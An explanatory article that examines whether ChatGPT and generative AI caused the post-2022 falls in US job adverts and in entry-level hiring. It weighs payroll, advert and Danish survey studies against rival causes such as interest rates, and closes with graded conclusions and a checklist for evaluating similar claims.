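In 2025 a graph of US job openings and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, spread widely on social media. The two had moved roughly together for two decades but diverged at the end of 2022. By October 2025 share prices had risen by more than 70% since ChatGPT's launch and openings had fallen by roughly 30%, according to *Since ChatGPT launched, job openings are down 30%* (Smith, 2025). Versions that circulated in finance circles linked the split to ChatGPT, as *Has ChatGPT irreversibly altered the American economy?* (Deseret News, 2025) reports. The journalist Derek Thompson, who called it the scariest chart in the world, rebuilt it from official data and found that the numbers were real.

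### Stating the claim

People have used the graph and similar data to support at least three claims:

- ChatGPT caused the fall in all American job openings.
- ChatGPT started the fall in adverts for software developers.
- Generative AI has reduced the hiring of beginners in the occupations it affects most.

The graph is poor evidence for any of them, because share prices don't show how many job openings there would have been without AI. Enthusiasm for AI could have pushed up share prices while something else reduced hiring.

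The size of the fall also counts against the first claim. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) scores occupations from 0 to 1, based partly on which tasks people already use AI to automate. Fewer than 10% of workers and vacancies are in occupations that score 0.4 or more. If those occupations accounted for 10% of openings in 2022 and then lost half of them to AI, total openings would fall by 5%, leaving most of the 30% fall unexplained. AI may have affected other occupations too, but to explain the rest of the fall, it would need to have cut hiring in jobs that it can hardly do.

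### When the adverts turned

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, note that adverts for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, used data from Lightcast, a company that collects adverts from across the web. They found that adverts for the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations also peaked early, in March and April 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT's launch.

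ChatGPT therefore can't have started the fall. An earlier AI tool is an unlikely cause too. GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, became generally available only in June 2022, and it can't explain why conditions also worsened for office and administrative workers.

ChatGPT could still have deepened a fall that was already under way. Testing this requires a counterfactual, which the pandemic makes hard to choose. Suppose an index of software adverts stood at 100 before the pandemic, 220 in early 2022, 160 at ChatGPT's launch and 70 two years later. The index fell 56% after the launch, but if it would have returned to 100 without ChatGPT, the shortfall is only 30%, and even that could have causes other than AI.

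The New York Fed's researchers compared adverts for occupations more exposed to AI with those for less exposed occupations from 2018 to 2025. They found that the gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear extra break after ChatGPT's launch, and stabilised after 2023. If AI were gradually replacing workers, the gap should have kept growing as more firms adopted it.

### The rivals

Several other changes affected the same occupations at about the same time.

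| Rival | Date | Size | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022 | From near zero to above 5% by mid-2023 | Less hiring at all levels of experience in sectors sensitive to borrowing costs |
| Correction after pandemic over-hiring | Boom from 2020 to early 2022 | Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed | A fall that stops near the old level |
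| Tax treatment of research spending | Tax years from 2022 | Firms had to deduct domestic research costs over five years instead of at once | Less hiring by firms that develop software, and little change elsewhere |
| Changes in advertising | Large by 2026 | Adverts per hire up 264% in a year | Adverts and hiring move apart |

The tax change could be expensive for a small software company. Suppose a company earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers. It made no profit, but the new rules let it deduct only a tenth of that spending in the first year. At the 21% federal rate, it owed $189,000 in tax on a taxable profit of $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how the change affected employment, so its share of the fall in job adverts is unknown.

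The figure for adverts per hire comes from the July edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). A rise in adverts per hire would tend to hide a fall in hiring. If adverts drop by 30% while adverts per hire rise by 20%, the number of hires falls by 42% (0.70 ÷ 1.20 = 0.58). AI may be part of the reason for the rise, because a tool that writes adverts makes it easy for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

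### The strongest evidence for an AI effect

The best evidence that AI has affected hiring comes from payroll records, which count workers instead of adverts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the same American firms, all clients of the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using earlier ratings of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

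Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

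The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

The pandemic boom can explain only part of the change. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and brought the gap back near its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

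Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether other features of an occupation could explain the difference. The table shows how much worse young workers' employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with data since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
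| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and it is hard to know whether the adjustment is right. If the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

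### How the headline number changed

In the November 2025 version of the same study, the decline was 16%, which is not directly comparable with the new 19%. The 16% came from comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affects a whole firm equally. Without that adjustment, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The comparison within firms has become less convincing. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reported that with this adjustment the decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier fall. In the researchers' August 2026 revision, the estimates still pointed to a decline, but their precision varied between samples and they were sensitive to improvements in data processing.

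ADP's clients may not represent the whole country either. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large census survey, whose interval includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than other young people. The fall in white-collar business jobs therefore looks real, but applying the 19% figure to the whole economy would be a mistake.

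### The case for another cause, or a later start

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that the fall came too early for AI to have caused it. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 6% of large American businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services. It seems unlikely that a chatbot could have replaced so many beginners within seven months of its release. This is a strong objection to a large effect in 2023, but it doesn't apply to 2025 or 2026, when the models were far more capable and many more people used them at work.

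They also point out that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group automatically. If an occupation hires nobody for a year, its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds replace them, so the 22–25 group loses a quarter of its members. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

A single, permanent cut in hiring can widen the gap for years. Suppose firms hire only 22-year-olds, and in spring 2022 they permanently cut that intake by 20%. With no further cuts, the 22–25 group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, in spring 2026. The continued widening, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat as evidence against a temporary shock, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Real firms also hire people aged 23 to 25, so the adjustment should take less than four years, and further widening in 2027 would be difficult to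 explain this way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree. People enter those jobs at more similar ages whether or not AI can do the work, so ageing should matter less. That helps their case, but it doesn't show why firms hired fewer people.

If AI mainly replaces beginners, adverts for junior roles should have fallen more than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel, as did the New York Fed's researchers. That fits a general slowdown better than it fits AI replacing beginners. But employers may have kept advertising junior roles and given them to more experienced applicants, which adverts alone can't show.

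### Why two tests of interest rates disagree

Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. When they modelled the effect as starting at the launch, they found a large increase in risk linked to AI exposure. That increase disappeared when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

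Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for interest rates and found almost no change. The studies examine different outcomes, and claims data miss many recent graduates, who often can't claim. But the studies also adjust for interest rates differently, and both methods have weaknesses.

Neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test nor Frank's settles the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an estimate of how strongly each occupation had reacted to interest rates before 2020, which mostly reflects industries that make goods and so may not capture how software companies reacted in 2022. Frank's model estimates from the data how exposed occupations responded. However, interest rates were low before ChatGPT and high for most of the time afterwards, so the model's estimate of their effect could include some of the effect of AI.

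### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked 25,000 Danish workers whether they used chatbots, rather than relying on exposure scores. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 highly exposed occupations, and the researchers linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. Chatbot users' earnings did not change relative to those of non-users, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours.

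They found the same kind of decline among young Danish workers in exposed occupations as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career jobs any more than other workplaces did. If AI were replacing these workers, the firms using it most should presumably have cut more.

This is the best evidence against an early effect, but the comparison group was partly exposed, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. The data also stop at the end of 2024, so they can't rule out an effect that began in 2025.

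Studies of the whole workforce could easily miss an employment shortfall among beginners. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that AI exposure was related to changes in employment or unemployment. According to the Stanford institute SIEPR, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among young workers in those two groups would be only about 1% of total employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19).

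### What the 2026 figures change

The newest figures strengthen the case that something lasting has happened to beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." American software adverts have begun to recover. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, alongside a 20% fall in young developers' employment. This pattern would fit AI making experienced developers more useful and beginners less so, but it would also fit a recovery in which cautious employers hire experienced people first.

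Other reports don't show such a clear divide. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes a growing decline in vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including jobs that require several years' experience. The advert figures are also unstable. Revelio Labs put the gap in adverts between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September. AI's effect on the economy can't have changed that much in two months.

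An AI effect on beginners' jobs has therefore become more plausible, mainly because the gap has lasted and the technology has improved. The claim that ChatGPT set off the slump in adverts has become weaker, because its timing problem now appears in several independent datasets.

### Grading the conclusions

The conclusion of *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) is stronger than its evidence supports. The data are job adverts in New York City, and a count of adverts can't identify the cause of a fall.

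| Grade | Fair wording | Overstated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Software adverts began to fall months before ChatGPT's launch. | AI has had no effect on software jobs. |
| Established | At the ADP firms studied, young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with other jobs. | AI has destroyed a fifth of entry-level jobs. |
| Probable | Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom caused much of the early fall in adverts. | Interest rates explain everything. |
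| Probable, with less confidence | Generative AI has contributed to weaker hiring of beginners in some white-collar occupations since about 2024. | ChatGPT closed the door on graduates in 2022. |
| Undetermined | Researchers don't yet know how much of the shortfall AI caused, or whether it has reduced the total number of adverts. | The studies cancel out, so the effect is zero. |

The fourth conclusion is the most open to dispute. The main reasons to accept it are that the fall is concentrated where AI automates tasks and the timing since 2024 is plausible. The Danish results and the effect of adjusting for education are good reasons to treat it as tentative. Payroll records that also show which firms use AI, how heavily, and since when would provide better evidence.

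### A checklist for similar claims

1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the AI system, the people affected, the outcome and the dates.
2. Find out whether the data measure the same thing throughout. For adverts, check how many it takes to make one hire.
3. Date the turn in the series, using several years of data from before the launch.
4. List the rival explanations with their dates and sizes, and write down what each one predicts that AI does not.
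5. Identify the counterfactual, then see how much the estimate changes with another reasonable one.
6. Repeat the analysis on placebo dates, and on a group that the rivals could affect but AI could not.
7. Multiply the share of people exposed by a plausible effect on each, and check whether the result is large enough to explain the change.
8. Look for the same pattern in an independent source. If a study has several versions, compare the same measure in each.
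9. Grade each conclusion separately, and describe the result that would change the grade.
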